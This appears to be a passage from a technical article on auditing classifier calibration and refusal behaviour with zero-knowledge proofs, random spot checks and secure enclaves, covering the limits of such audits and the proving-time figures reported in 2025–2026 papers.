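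Chance also causes false alarms in small bins. If a model's true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the accuracy measured on 100 inputs has a standard error of five percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 2,500 inputs in that bin alone. An auditor that uses fewer inputs to save time must therefore accept a larger α, which makes small groups harder to protect.

### Manipulation and errors that the audit misses

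The reference dataset must contain enough inputs from the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group from the reference data, detection became steadily less reliable. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect needs data that covers a broad range of groups, and small groups are the easiest to leave out.

A bin can also pass the test when the model's confidence is wrong for a group within it. Suppose 50 members of a group get a confidence of 0.6 and the model is right about 46 of them. If the same bin holds 450 other people with a confidence of 0.6, and the model is right about 252 of them, the bin's accuracy is 298 out of 500, or 59.6%, so it passes. The auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the test for each group it wants to protect. This should add little computation, because the computationally demanding proofs about the model's probabilities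 can be reused for every group.

The provider should commit to its model before it sees the reference data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a model can pass an audit on data its provider already knew and still behave differently on fresh data. They propose using test data that is independent of the model.

Good calibration doesn't make a score useful for abstention either. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the client with a 5% limit would decline every answer and the client with a 25% limit would accept every answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise concludes that calibration alone can't fix a score that ranks answers badly. An auditor could also ask for a proof of the error rate at 80% coverage, which depends on the ranking.

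The audit provides the least assurance about OOD inputs because it compares predictions with correct labels, and a photograph of a lorry has no correct label in a classifier of four animals. A model could pass the audit on thousands of animal photographs and then label the lorry a dog with 98% confidence. Distorted photographs have correct labels, but Ovadia and colleagues found that networks can be badly miscalibrated on them, so passing the audit on clean photographs guarantees little about distorted ones.

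The same tools could test refusals directly. The auditor could supply 1,000 familiar photographs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the provider could prove that its detector accepts at least 950 of the familiar photographs and at most 200 of the unfamiliar ones. This would test FPR95 without revealing the scores. Confidential Guardian doesn't include such a test, and passing it would be little evidence of how the detector handles kinds of unfamiliar photograph that the auditor hadn't thought of.

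### Faster proofs in 2026

A passed audit covers the committed model, but the provider could still serve clients with another one. Luck and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which the provider publishes the commitment and proves for each query that the answer came from that model. For a refusal, the provider could prove that the confidence was below the agreed limit without revealing the confidence. Each proof adds to the client's wait, so the time it takes matters even more than the time the audit takes.

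These proofs have become faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into blocks of layers and proves the blocks in parallel. The provider commits once to the values passed from one block to the next and uses that commitment in both proofs, so it can't change the values in between. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the method cut the proving time for one image on VGG16, a convolutional network, from 67 to 20.6 seconds. The client checks the proof in about a thousandth of a second.

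*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system, zkPyTorch, takes 2.2 seconds per image for the same kind of network. At that speed, the 4,741 proofs for a reference dataset the size of UTKFace's would take about three hours instead of 18 days. The comparison is rough because the networks and machines differ.

Proofs for language models still take far longer. zkComposer's parallel blocks cut the time to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from 147.7 seconds to 30.6, but running the model without a proof takes less than 0.1 seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* gives 150 seconds per token for the much larger Llama-3 8B, so a 300-token answer would take over 12 hours. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proving time of 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds published for an older system, but for a model with only about 250,000 parameters.

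A client can discourage cheating without getting a proof for every query. The provider could commit to each reply when sending it, and the client could later pick some at random and ask for proofs. If the provider cheated on 2% of queries, 150 random checks would catch at least one instance with 95% probability. At 20.6 seconds each, the proofs would take 52 minutes.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save time within each proof instead. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, and the client checks a few of them along a random path from output to input. This takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee. It also reveals parts of the model, which makes it a poor fit for a provider that withholds scores to prevent copying.

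Proofs of training would show how the provider obtained the model, which a proof about an answer doesn't. In 2025, Rabanser and colleagues considered such proofs infeasible for all but simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it does so by timing individual operations and adding them up. Even a complete proof would show only that the provider followed the stated procedure, not that it chose suitable data.

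### Secure hardware as an alternative

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, or enclave, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement of which program and model it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an enclave to run safety tests on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. A calibration audit could run the same way, without the auditor seeing the provider's model or the provider seeing the auditor's data.

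Their enclave produced 100,000 tokens for $5.80, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 cost on the same number of ordinary processor cores and about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with graphics processors that support enclaves. An enclave is still far cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof, but both parties have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves.

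*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers. It rated the technique as still requiring research and development.
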